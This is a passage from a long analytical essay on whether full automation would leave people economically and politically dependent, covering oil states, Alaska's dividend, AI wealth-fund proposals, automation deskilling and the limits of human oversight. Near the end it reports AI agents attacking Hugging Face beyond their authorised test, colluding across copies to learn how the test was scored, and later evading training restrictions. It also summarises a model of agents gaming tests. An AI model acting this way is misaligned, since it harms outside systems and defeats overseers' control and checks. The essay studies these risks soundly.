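They also cite a military precedent from a 2024 study by McInnes and colleagues. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so a small elite in chariots dominated the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many foot soldiers, and power and wealth then spread more widely. Military machines could concentrate power again if only a few people controlled them.

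Drago and Laine expect competition between countries to discourage generosity, because a country that taxed its AI companies to pay everyone a basic income could fall behind. How far behind depends on growth. If supporting everyone at today's standard takes a fraction s of today's output, and output grows by a factor of g, the cost falls to

s / g

If s is 30% and output grows tenfold, the cost is 3% of output, about what many countries spend on their armed forces. Drago and Laine answer that competition and greed have no natural limit. Still, giving up 3% takes much less goodwill than giving up 30%. Their argument is a stronger reason to expect that people's income will be insecure than that it will be low.

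They also underrate motives other than money and fear. Rich democracies pay for the care of people with advanced dementia, who will never work or fight again, because relatives and other voters insist on it. P4 therefore depends heavily on whether voters could keep insisting.

### Whether people would resist in time

Votes help to protect a retired postman's pension, even though the government needs nothing from him. A majority that had lost its jobs could also vote to tax the machines. But somebody has to carry out the result of an election, and a president who controlled the machines that police the streets might ignore it. That would be much harder if courts, regional governments and rival companies had their own machines. P4 is therefore much more plausible if P3 is already true.

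The philosopher Petr Jedlička objects more broadly, in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), that Kulveit and colleagues count only the feedback that makes people weaker, and describe a society that slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He points out that people respond to what they believe is coming. A sound bank can fail because its customers think it is failing and withdraw their money. Similarly, people who think they are about to lose their power may organise against it years in advance. He therefore expects conflict, reversals and different outcomes in different countries.

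Some of this opposition already exists. Byrne (2026), in *A Piece of the Machine*, describes how American hostility to data centres has spread across party lines. Senator Bernie Sanders, a democratic socialist from Vermont, and Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, have both called for a halt to new construction. Residents can obstruct an AI company without working for it, because the company needs land, electricity and permits.

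Jedlička argues convincingly that people would not lose their power quietly. But the resistance he describes mostly relies on leverage that people still have, such as the ability to strike. His objection therefore casts more doubt on whether societies would reach P4 than on whether people would be weak if they did.

Critics have also asked whether anything so drastic could happen while machines lack legal rights. If machines can't own property, their profits belong to a person or organisation that a government can tax. In a forum discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one of its co-authors replied that people could be seriously disempowered even if this and similar safeguards never completely failed. The co-author still considered the denial of rights to AI the most important safeguard, and expected it to be the first to start weakening.

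A LessWrong reader of *The Intelligence Curse* found that scenario implausible for a different reason. The scenario seems to assume that AI stops improving once it can do every job, just before it becomes dangerous in itself, and that a handful of people then control systems of roughly equal ability. If AI keeps improving, a society of few masters and many dependants might not last long enough to matter.

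### Oil and democracy

The best evidence about governments that don't need their people's taxes comes from *rentier states*, which live on income such as oil revenue. In "Does Oil Hinder Democracy?" (2001), the American political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and, in simplified form, estimated

D(i,t) = a + b × oil(i,t−5) + other factors

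Here D is the democracy score of country i in year t, and oil is the value of its oil exports relative to its economy five years earlier. The other factors include income and the Muslim share of the population. He found that b was negative both in the Middle East and elsewhere. A country that relied on oil as heavily as Nigeria did in 1995 scored about 1.5 points lower than it otherwise would have.

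Ross found some support for three explanations. Oil-rich governments taxed little and spent freely, which reduced demands for a say in government. They could afford stronger security forces. Their people were also slower to move into the kinds of education and work that tend to make people politically active.

The constant a in this equation is the same for every country. If Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ for old reasons unrelated to oil, some of that difference may be wrongly included in b as an effect of oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo avoided this problem in "Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?" (2011) by studying how each country changed over time. Their data covered as many as 168 countries, in some cases back to 1800, so they could often observe a country before its first oil well. They also compared producers with neighbours that had no oil, to estimate how the producers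 would have developed without it. They found no tendency for oil or minerals to promote dictatorship in the long run, and some of their results suggested the opposite. Venezuela, for example, became a democracy in 1958, after decades of exporting oil.

Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data in 2014 and found that oil did hinder transitions to democracy, but only from about 1980. Their explanation is that foreign companies controlled most of the oil in developing countries until the 1970s and kept much of the profit. Governments then nationalised the industry and took the profit themselves. If this is right, oil harms democracy mainly when the money goes straight to the rulers. A government that owned the machines might therefore be more dangerous than one that had to collect taxes from many separate owners.

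A government with oil income can do without taxpayers, but it still needs soldiers, clerks and engineers. Machines could replace all of them, so in this respect comparing automated states to oil states understates the danger. The comparison may overstate the danger for rich democracies, because most oil states were poor and undemocratic before they found oil. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

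Full automation may also differ from resource wealth in its effect on growth. According to Econbrowser's *Is a Natural Resource Curse Crowding Out US Renewable Energy?*, an average country with half its exports in fuels and minerals grew 0.9% a year more slowly from 1970 to 2024 than one with no such resources. Full automation would probably speed growth up, leaving more to share.

### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

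Rulers with similar oil income can treat their people very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had its own autocrat who had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained in extreme poverty.

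The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote on the two countries, attribute such differences to the threat of revolt. Sultan Qaboos took power in Oman in 1970 during a rebellion in the south, so he had good reason to win people over with schools and clinics. The rebellion gave Omanis leverage even though he barely needed their taxes. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of revolt would work against a government with advanced AI, which could spot a revolt early and defeat it with drones. They add that a ruler who gives in to a threat can return to repression once the threat passes.

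Norwegians live well and can vote their government out. When companies discovered large oil reserves there in 1969, Norway had been an independent and stable democracy since 1905, with honest officials, effective courts and a critical press. The government invests its oil money in a fund now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. Drago and Laine credit the institutions Norway had before the oil.

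The reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and the Democratic Republic of Congo, another of its examples, differ in too many ways to show that institutions made the difference. The same is true of Norway and Oman. One difference is that Norway's government depends more on its people for revenue, which gives them leverage. Norway gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, compared with 75% in Saudi Arabia, and most of the rest comes from taxes on people who work and spend. Norway therefore has both old institutions and a government that needs its taxpayers, and nobody has seen how well those institutions would protect people if the government stopped needing them. Masi and Ricciuti's result is some evidence that institutions help, but the democracies they studied also needed workers.

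The Gulf monarchies also show that being needed is not enough to give people political power or security. In the United Arab Emirates, foreigners make up nearly nine-tenths of the population and do most of the work, but they can't vote, and an employer can easily replace any one of them. Citizens receive generous benefits and secure public jobs, even though the economy needs their work much less. Citizenship there protects people better than being needed does. But citizens are still dependants, since they can't remove the ruling families who provide the benefits. Pettit would say that those families dominate the citizens, however generous the families are.

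### Alaska's dividend

Replacing wages with another income need not make people dependants. An *allowance* is income that someone else decides to pay and can stop paying, while an *ownership stake* is the recipient's legally protected share in the machines or their profits, though the payments can look the same.

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth since 1982. The state constitution protects the capital of the Permanent Fund, which holds the money, but only an ordinary law sets the dividend formula. In 2016, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of that year's payment, leaving each resident $1,022. A state senator and two former legislators sued. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the dividend is like other spending, so legislators have to approve it every year and the governor can veto it. Alaskans have no right to any amount beyond what the legislature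 has approved.

Payments have varied widely since then. The state paid $3,284 in 2022, including help with energy costs, and $1,000 in 2025. The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, but it bought more than three times as much as the 2025 payment.

In 2026, the Alaska House cut the Permanent Fund dividend in its draft budget from about $3,800 to about $1,500 when three Republicans from the minority sided with the majority, according to KTOO's *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend* (2026). The larger dividend would have required nearly $1.5 billion from the state's savings. The Senate preferred a $1,000 dividend and a $150 energy rebate, as KTOO reported in *Alaska Senate approves $13.9 billion draft state budget and $1,150 payments* (2026). The governor could lower the amount the two chambers agreed on but not raise it. When he signed the budget in June, he vetoed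 $89.5 million of spending but did not cut school funding, according to Stone's *Gov. Dunleavy vetoes $89.5M from Alaska budget but leaves school funding intact* (2026).

In KTOO's *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices* (2026), Senator Bert Stedman defends a low dividend by asking whether Alaskans want schools for their children or large cheques, at a time when some school buildings are falling apart. Senate President Gary Stevens adds that the fund already pays for most of the state's general spending, so Alaskans would otherwise face an income or sales tax. But economists say that cutting the dividend works like a regressive tax, hurting poor residents most.

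The dividend is therefore an allowance, even if Alaskans regard it as their share of the oil. They aren't dependants in P4's sense, because most have other income and all adult citizens can vote. But their votes haven't protected the dividend very well, since voters also want schools and low taxes. A legislature that had to support everyone from one fund would face the same choices with much more at stake.

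### Owning a share

Alaska also has an example of an ownership stake. In 1971, Congress settled the land claims of Alaska Natives by creating corporations that received 44 million acres and nearly $1 billion. About 80,000 Natives became shareholders. They elect the directors, and the state legislature can't divert their dividends to pay for schools.

Congress at first barred Alaska Natives from selling their shares in Native corporations for twenty years. It later extended the ban for as long as a corporation's shareholders wanted to keep it, because many Natives feared that outsiders would end up owning their land. Russia's experience suggests that the fear was reasonable. From 1992, the Russian government gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people quickly sold theirs for a little cash, and well-connected investors bought vouchers in bulk.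 A ban on sales makes it harder for such buyers to acquire people's stakes, but it also prevents shareholders from selling their stakes in a badly run company.

Property rights give small owners some protection because large owners want those rights upheld too. A legislature can cut a dividend without alarming anyone who doesn't receive it, but confiscating small shareholdings would make billionaires nervous. Even so, owners rely on other people to enforce their rights. A guest interviewed by Wilbin imagines a small group who legally own a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times the size of today's, but who produce nothing and decide nothing. The guest thinks it unclear whether anyone would respect their property, though keeping them alive would be very cheap.

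Marshall Brain's novella *Manna* (2003) contrasts two ways of supporting people whose work is not needed. In its United States, robots have taken nearly all the jobs. The government houses and feeds the unemployed for free in cheap dormitories, but robots turn them back if they walk too far. In Australia, people with shares in a new community each receive the same number of credits every week and spend them as they like on what the robots make. The narrator can move there because his father bought shares for the family.

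Robots could feed and house everyone in either society, so Brain attributes the difference between them to ownership. But the Australians in his story also have computers implanted in their spines, which can disable the body of anyone about to commit a crime. An equal share of the robots would be little comfort to someone who had no say over that system. The shares also help only those whose families bought them in time.

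### Proposals for sharing the income from AI

By the autumn of 2026, politicians and company leaders had proposed several ways of sharing AI's profits, but none had become law. The most detailed was a bill Bernie Sanders introduced in June. According to The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI*, leading AI firms with annual revenue of at least $200 million would hand over 50% of their stock in a one-time tax. The stock would go into a fund worth about $7 trillion, which would pay out 5%, or $350 billion, a year. That is roughly $1,030 for each of about 340 million Americans.

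The stake behind that payment is worth about $20,600 per person, while Norway's fund holds more than $300,000 per person. The bookkeeper who lost a $50,000 salary would need a stake of $1 million to replace it at the same 5% payout, so the fund would have to become nearly fifty times as valuable. This might happen under full automation, because AI companies could then be worth far more than today, but the bill's first payments would only supplement wages.

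Individual Americans would hold no shares under Sanders's plan, although he calls it public ownership. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would manage the fund and could use its votes to block company decisions it judged harmful to the country. Congress could later change the payout, as Alaska's legislature has done. The plan would reduce private owners' control but give seven people control over half the stock of every leading AI company. A president who filled the commission with loyal members would gain enormous influence. This is an example of the burden that Kulveit and colleagues think redistribution shifts onto the state.

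Critics of the plan worry more about markets. They say large government holdings could distort competition, discourage innovation and give officials too much influence over the industry, according to Business Report's *Bernie Sanders proposes national AI wealth fund*. Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, argues that technology companies are too unlike the industries behind the funds in Norway and Alaska. For example, an AI company, unlike an oil field, can move many of its staff and much of its work abroad. The New Republic supports the idea but points out that taxpayers would profit from unpopular data centres and from the loss of American jobs. It also says the bill is unlikely to pass.

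In 2025 President Trump ordered officials to plan a national wealth fund, and his government took a stake in the chipmaker Intel. Such shares bring money to the government without entitling any citizen to a payment. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may want the government as a shareholder because it could insure them against regulation, Chinese competition and their difficulty in making a profit. In Britain, the Labour MP Liam Byrne has called for a National AI Dividend Fund, which would help build the machines and share the wealth they create.

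Futurism's *Bernie Sanders Announces Plan to Seize Half of AI Industry* compares Sanders's plan with ideas from technology leaders. Elon Musk has called for a "universal high income". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has suggested "universal basic compute", which would give people free access to AI tools they couldn't otherwise afford. People who could rent out their computing power would be closer to owning a machine than people who receive a cheque. But the computing power would still be an allowance if a company or government could reduce it at will.

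Jeff Bezos has proposed that the lower-earning half of Americans pay no tax. That would help them immediately, but if the argument from leverage is right, it would also give the government one less reason to care whether they prosper.

People have their best chance of getting a legally protected stake while others still need them. In 1976, the year before oil began to flow through the state's main pipeline, Alaskans voted to protect the Permanent Fund, but not its dividend, in their constitution.

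## Whether those in charge would stay in charge

A legal stake in a machine protects its owner against other people, but it doesn't make the machine do what the owner wants. According to P5, the few who direct the machines would become dependants too, because they would come to rely on systems they could neither check nor do without. Even if his machines never refused an order, a master could lose control because he didn't know which orders to give.

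### Wiener's warning and Turing's forecast

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, attacked the belief that people can always interfere with a machine because they made it. This is the article that Michael quoted on checkers. Wiener granted that people might eventually understand any machine they could build. But the machine might finish its work long before they did. A driver heading for a wall has to notice it, realise what it means and brake before the car gets there. Intervening therefore helps only if

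t(notice) + t(understand) + t(act) < t(harm)

An off switch lets an operator stop a machine quickly, but it doesn't help him notice sooner that he should. Wiener compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has healthy muscles but can't stand up because he can't sense his body's position. His industrial example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which did exactly what its owner had asked. The owner could stop it any day, but he might be bankrupt before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier.

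Wiener also worried about machines that learned to fight wars by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game didn't match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and destroy the country.

He thought slavery had the same problem. Owners wanted slaves to be both intelligent and subservient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". A clever Greek philosopher who belonged to a less intelligent Roman must often have dominated his master's actions. This is more an observation than a proof. The Greek had wishes of his own, and his master depended on him for advice. An intelligent machine would pose the same danger only if its goals differed from its owner's, or if it obeyed orders that left the owner worse off.

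Turing (1951) had already gone further in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC. He said that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, so "at some stage" people should expect them "to take control". He referred his audience to *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's 1872 novel, in which people destroy their machines for fear of this. Turing gave a reason to expect machines to become more capable than people, but he didn't explain how they would gain control. Wiener's argument is more useful because it identifies what the people in charge would lack.

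### How control could slip away

A port might have software plan every crane movement and a human planner approve each one. If a rival port drops the approvals and unloads ships faster, shipping lines start to go there. The first port then has its planner approve movements in batches, and later only those the software flags as unusual. Nobody at the port has decided to give up control, and the planner's job description may not have changed. Michael quoted an official at a large electrical company who said the only questions left about automation were how far to go and how fast.

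The planner then gets out of practice. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic account of this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), drawing mostly on chemical plants and other continuous industrial processes. She explained that an experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while a novice keeps overshooting in both directions. Skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent a long time watching an automatic system may have become a novice again. He has to take over when something is wrong, which is when he needs more skill than usual. He also needs to know what the process has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in up to half an hour early to get a feel for this.

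Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. At one plant, managers had to be present at night, or the operators switched the process back to manual. She mentioned this to show how much the operators valued their skill, but running the process by hand would also have kept them in practice.

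Two air crashes in 2009 show what can happen when a machine returns control to people. The New Atlantis' *The Tools of Their Tools*, a review of Nicholas Carr's book *The Glass Cage*, describes how the autopilot of a small airliner disconnected near Buffalo, New York, as the aircraft came close to stalling. The captain pulled back on the controls when he should have pushed forward, and fifty people died. A few months later, a first officer made the same mistake over the Atlantic after ice blocked his aircraft's speed sensors, and all 228 people on board died. The review accepts that automation has made flying safer overall, even though pilots can lose skill.

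Next, the overseer loses the ability to judge the work. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching for more than about half an hour when little happened on a display. Making them keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. In 1995, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted a navigation system with a damaged antenna for more than thirty hours, until the ship ran aground.

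An alert overseer would face a harder problem, and Bainbridge concluded that he "has been given an impossible task". The company installed the computer because it made better decisions than he did, using more information in less time. He can't check its decisions as it makes them, so he can only judge whether they look acceptable. If he disagrees with one, it isn't clear why anyone should prefer his opinion.

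Finally, stopping the machine becomes too expensive. Bainbridge thought that a process which was cheap to shut down should simply shut itself down when it failed, but an aircraft in flight has no such option. Someone who suspects a fault should stop a machine if

p × H > C

Stopping a machine that may be faulty is worthwhile when the chance that the fault is real, multiplied by the harm it would do, exceeds the cost of stopping. Suppose a port's planner thinks the software that runs the cranes may be about to cause a $50 million accident. If dockers can take over while engineers spend a day checking, at a cost of $2 million, she should stop the cranes when the chance is above 4%. If nobody remembers how to run the port by hand and it has to close at a cost of $20 million, she should wait until the chance is above 40%, and she will also be worse at estimating it.

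Each step makes the next one more likely, but people can interrupt the sequence. Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice if that was impractical. Airlines still train pilots in simulators, and none can save money by stopping because regulators require all of them to do it. Such training gets harder to justify as machines improve. Bainbridge's last irony was that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training people.

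### What happened to doctors who used AI

Some of the best evidence on whether experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for polyps, growths that might turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected polyps on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. After that, the centres used the system on some dates and not others, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

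The researchers compared 795 unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before AI arrived with 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

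Pedersen, Mori and colleagues found no such loss in Norway (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they had it, and after it was taken away. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

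| Doctors | Alone, before AI | With AI | Alone, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, Budzyń and colleagues | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Experienced, Pedersen and colleagues | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced, Pedersen and colleagues | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more with AI. Their rate afterwards did not differ significantly from their initial rate, once the researchers allowed for differences between individual doctors. Of all 13 doctors, six did worse at the end than at the start, five did better and two stayed about the same.

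Timing may explain the different results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss might be temporary, in which case it would reflect attention more than skill. A doctor who is used to having polyps pointed out may look less carefully on days when the system is off.

The Polish result may also have little to do with AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, nearly twice as many as in the first. Hurried doctors would probably find fewer polyps, but the researchers had no record of how long each examination took. Most of the fall came from the five women among the doctors, whose rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the fourteen men's rate dropped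 from 25.2% to 22.4%. The women's rate started unusually high, so some of their fall may have been a return to normal. Doctors found almost as many advanced adenomas per examination in the second period as in the first.

The Norwegian study could have missed a loss of skill too. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than twenty examinations in the last period. That period came on average 17 months after the first, and ordinary learning in between could have hidden any harm from AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. By contrast, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six endoscopists and reported that those who had trained with AI performed better in their later colonoscopies.

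None of these doctors closely resembles Bainbridge's operator, because they still held the instrument and watched the screen at every examination, whether or not the AI was on. The studies are therefore weak evidence of what happens when a machine does the whole job for ten years. A commentator quoted by the Science Media Centre asked whether losing human skill matters if AI finds more cancer, and answered that a biased system without good supervision could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale.

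### People who never learn the work

The supply of competent overseers also depends on beginners becoming skilled. In a randomised trial for Anthropic, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers, mostly junior, to complete tasks with a software library that was new to them, and gave half of them an AI assistant. On a quiz right afterwards, the assisted group scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The assisted group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be chance. Within that group, people who asked the assistant to explain things scored much higher on the quiz than those who had it write the code. The trial was small, and because it covered a single session, it can't show whether the assisted programmers would have caught up later.

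*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar result in an experiment where participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with help available on request, then alone again. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, and people asked more often when help cost them less, which is worrying if AI help keeps getting cheaper. But *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) warns that the evidence doesn't prove AI is eroding learning on a large scale. Records of how people use AI mostly show them applying skills they already have, and give little evidence of whether they are acquiring new ones.

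P5 is about the few, so whether anyone keeps learning matters more than whether most people stop. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. A style of practice associated with AI was correlated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those who had qualified for elite competitions. The paper's explanation is that contests without AI select people who use it to support their practice rather than replace it. If so, a society could keep a supply of specialists by testing people without machines. However, the evidence is only correlational, and an examination can select skilled people without making anyone more skilled.

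People can also stop using judgement they already have. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, used an automated classifier to search about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions. For example, someone might send her boyfriend a message Claude had written, without asking herself whether she meant it. They found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in about one conversation in 1,300, of distorted values in one in 2,100 and of distorted actions in one in 6,000.

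These rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 77,000 with a severe risk to beliefs. Users also rated the risky conversations higher than others, so a company that trained its models to please users might make the problem worse. The researchers measured the potential for harm, and usually couldn't see what people did after the conversation ended. They also didn't specifically study people in charge. An executive who asks a machine whether to trust its own report would be a more direct example of P5.

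### The Mamluks

The Mamluks of medieval Egypt were capable servants who displaced their masters. In the 1240s, the sultan al-Salih Ayyub bought large numbers of boys from the steppes north of the Black Sea and had them trained as soldiers, known as Mamluks. He had reason to prefer them to free troops, who had deserted him in the past. He died in 1249 as French crusaders were advancing up the Nile, and the Mamluks helped defeat them. His son Turanshah took the throne and began giving the best positions to his own followers, and the Mamluks killed him in May 1250. Turanshah's stepmother, who had also been a slave, ruled for a few months before a Mamluk commander replaced her. Mamluk sultans governed Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

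The dynasty had made itself dependent on its best soldiers. It couldn't dismiss them while an enemy army was in the country, and it had no other force strong enough to control them. The soldiers had been loyal to the man who bought and trained them, and his heir couldn't simply inherit that loyalty. Similarly, someone who buys a company and its machines might find that the machines' training still reflects what the previous owner wanted.

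Servants like these did not always win. The Ottoman sultans had their own slave infantry, the Janissaries, who deposed several sultans and killed one in 1622. Yet they never put one of their own on the throne, and in 1826 Sultan Mahmud II destroyed them with the help of loyal artillery. The artillery gave him what Emerson would call an alternative to the Janissaries.

Machines differ from the Mamluks in several ways, some of them reassuring. The Mamluks cared about their lives and careers before al-Salih bought them, and they killed his son because he threatened both. A machine would have a similar motive only if its training had produced goals that its owner's orders could block. Its developers can also copy it, test it in thousands of invented situations, retrain it or delete it, most of which al-Salih could not do with a cavalryman.

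In other respects, the comparison makes machines look safer than they may be. Mamluks were no more intelligent than other Egyptians, who could understand what the Mamluks were doing. The Mamluks also needed Egypt's farmers and merchants, so most people went on working and paying taxes under the new rulers. Machines that did every task better would not need human workers. Machines could also dominate their owners without overthrowing them, as Wiener's Greek philosopher dominated his master, if the owners approved whatever the machines proposed.

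### Directing something more capable

People who reject P5 often point out that checking can be easier than doing. It takes a while to find the two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 83 and 97 do. A less capable overseer could then direct a more capable machine by insisting on work she could check.

Checking a machine's work helps more with some mistakes than with others. When AI marks a polyp, the doctor can look at that spot and decide whether she agrees. But when it marks nothing, she has to search the whole bowel herself to find out whether it missed one, which is the job it was supposed to help with. Similarly, someone overseeing a machine that writes contracts can easily read a strange clause, but has to know what should be there to notice a missing one. In politics and business, the results of a decision may take years to appear, and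 nobody will know what would have happened otherwise.

Machines could also check machines. If one machine makes a serious mistake in 1% of jobs and a second machine misses 5% of those mistakes, only 5 jobs in 10,000 go wrong unnoticed. This assumes that the second machine doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. If it does for some fraction c of the mistakes, and always misses those, the share of jobs that go wrong unnoticed is

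e × (c + (1 − c) × m)

If one machine gets 1% of jobs wrong and a second machine checking its work misses 5% of those mistakes, 5 jobs in 10,000 go wrong unnoticed. If the two machines share blind spots that hide a fifth of the first's mistakes from the second, and the second still misses 5% of the rest, the number rises to 24. Two systems from the same company, trained on much the same data, could easily have that much overlap. Someone also has to notice when the checker has stopped working, which is the same worry Bainbridge had about alarms.

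The most familiar reply is that people have always directed experts they couldn't match. Kings who couldn't lead armies appointed generals, and patients choose surgeons. They look at results, ask other experts, and count on a surgeon wanting to keep her licence. But a king who can replace a general only with another general is safe only if some other general will obey him. If all the rival experts were machines, people would mostly be relying on machines to check machines, and licences and reputations would matter only to machines that had some reason to care about them.

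Owners could instead insist on machines whose decisions they could follow. Bainbridge argued that if a person must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods the person understands and work at a speed he can keep up with, even when this is less efficient. A port that did this would lose business to one that didn't, unless the law required both to do it.

Perhaps competition would punish owners whose machines misbehaved. In a model by Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, owners keep formal authority over AI agents but can't directly enforce how the agents use their computing capacity. An agent divides its capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. It gets credit both for the firm's profits and for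 the unauthorised task, and diverts capacity until

m × π = ψ / (b₀ + b)

On the left, π is the extra profit from one more unit of useful work, and m is the share of profit people can expect to keep after allowing for the risk of a disaster that hits every firm. The right side is what the agent gains from diverting one more unit, where b is the amount already diverted, ψ is the weight of the unauthorised task, and b₀ is a constant.

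Prices give some protection. As agents divert more, useful work becomes scarcer and each remaining unit earns more, so π rises and discourages further diversion. But diversion also makes a common disaster more likely, which lowers m. Useful work then becomes less rewarding for agents, which encourages them to divert more. The economy can end up with either a little diversion or a lot.

Owners in the model can pay to verify what their agents do. If every firm does this, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which undoes part of the benefit. A small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can still make people better off. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible numbers to see which outcome was more likely. Their central estimates implied little diversion for now, but AI models' estimates of how often AI misbehaves are not very strong evidence.

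### The attack on Hugging Face and the pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without authorisation. They were being tested on their ability to attack computer systems, and their targets were supposed to be inside the test. METR's investigation found that hundreds of agents had exchanged messages and joined the attack, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. This resembles Wiener's machine that wins the war game on points. It is also a problem for plans in which machines check one another, since separate copies of a system may cooperate when nobody intends them to.

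OpenAI was also slow to find out, despite having some of the world's best specialists. The attack ended on 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, but OpenAI established only on the 20th, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the company's technical report. Investigators could later reconstruct a good deal of what happened from the agents' messages and reasoning. This is evidence that people can still judge such systems, but so far they have done it after the event.

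But OpenAI could still stop its machines. It paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. In September, another agent got around a restriction on its internet access during training, and the company announced a much wider pause for its most capable models. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic also suspended some of its riskier training that summer, after its own models broke into other organisations' systems.

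These pauses count against the simplest version of the argument from competition. Two companies that were competing fiercely gave up time and probably money because they didn't trust their own systems. Of the four parts of mastery, OpenAI kept its legal right to direct the agents and its power to stop them. It lost their obedience for a few days, and it regained the ability to judge their work too late to prevent the attack. The September incident came less than a month after the largest training run resumed, so the first pause had evidently not solved the problem.

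Stopping the training run also caused relatively little disruption, because a training run has no customers and people waiting for GPT-6.1 Astra could keep using the models they already had. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September, between the two pauses. The vulnerable masters Coeckelbergh described would find it harder to stop, because they would need the machine they had come to distrust. Withdrawing a system that runs a port would require dockers and planners who could run the port without it, and somebody would have to have paid them to stay in practice during the years when the software worked.

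## What people do with their lives when they need not work

A port that kept dockers in practice for emergencies would also give them a regular place to go. Under full automation, hardly anyone would have such a job. Even if everyone had enough to live on, it would be unclear whether people had gained leisure or lost something they needed.

Unemployment means wanting a paid job and not having one. Leisure is time that people can spend on things they value for their own sake, because they don't need to work. Idleness is doing very little, and people can be idle at leisure, while unemployed or in a job. A man fishing on a Tuesday morning is at leisure if he has a pension and likes fishing, but unemployed if he is waiting for a factory to offer him work. Machines that took everyone's job would at first make people unemployed. They would have leisure only if they had an income and stopped wanting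 their jobs back.

### Aristotle's tools and Greek leisure

In the *Politics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle divided tools into lifeless and living ones. A ship's pilot, for example, has a lifeless rudder and a living lookout. Aristotle regarded a slave as a living tool too. He added that masters would not need slaves if tools could do their own work, like the moving statues of the legendary craftsman Daedalus. A shuttle would then weave and a plectrum play the lyre "without a hand to guide them". Because no such tools existed, the remark supported his defence of slavery.

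Aristotle also thought that people work in order to have leisure, and that leisure therefore can't exist merely to prepare them for more work. He thought it was for activities that are worthwhile in themselves, such as music, which earlier Greeks had taught their sons even though it was no use in business. He didn't think it was for amusement, which he compared to medicine because it refreshes people who are tired. Oddly, this implies that people who never work don't need amusement, because they have nothing to recover from.

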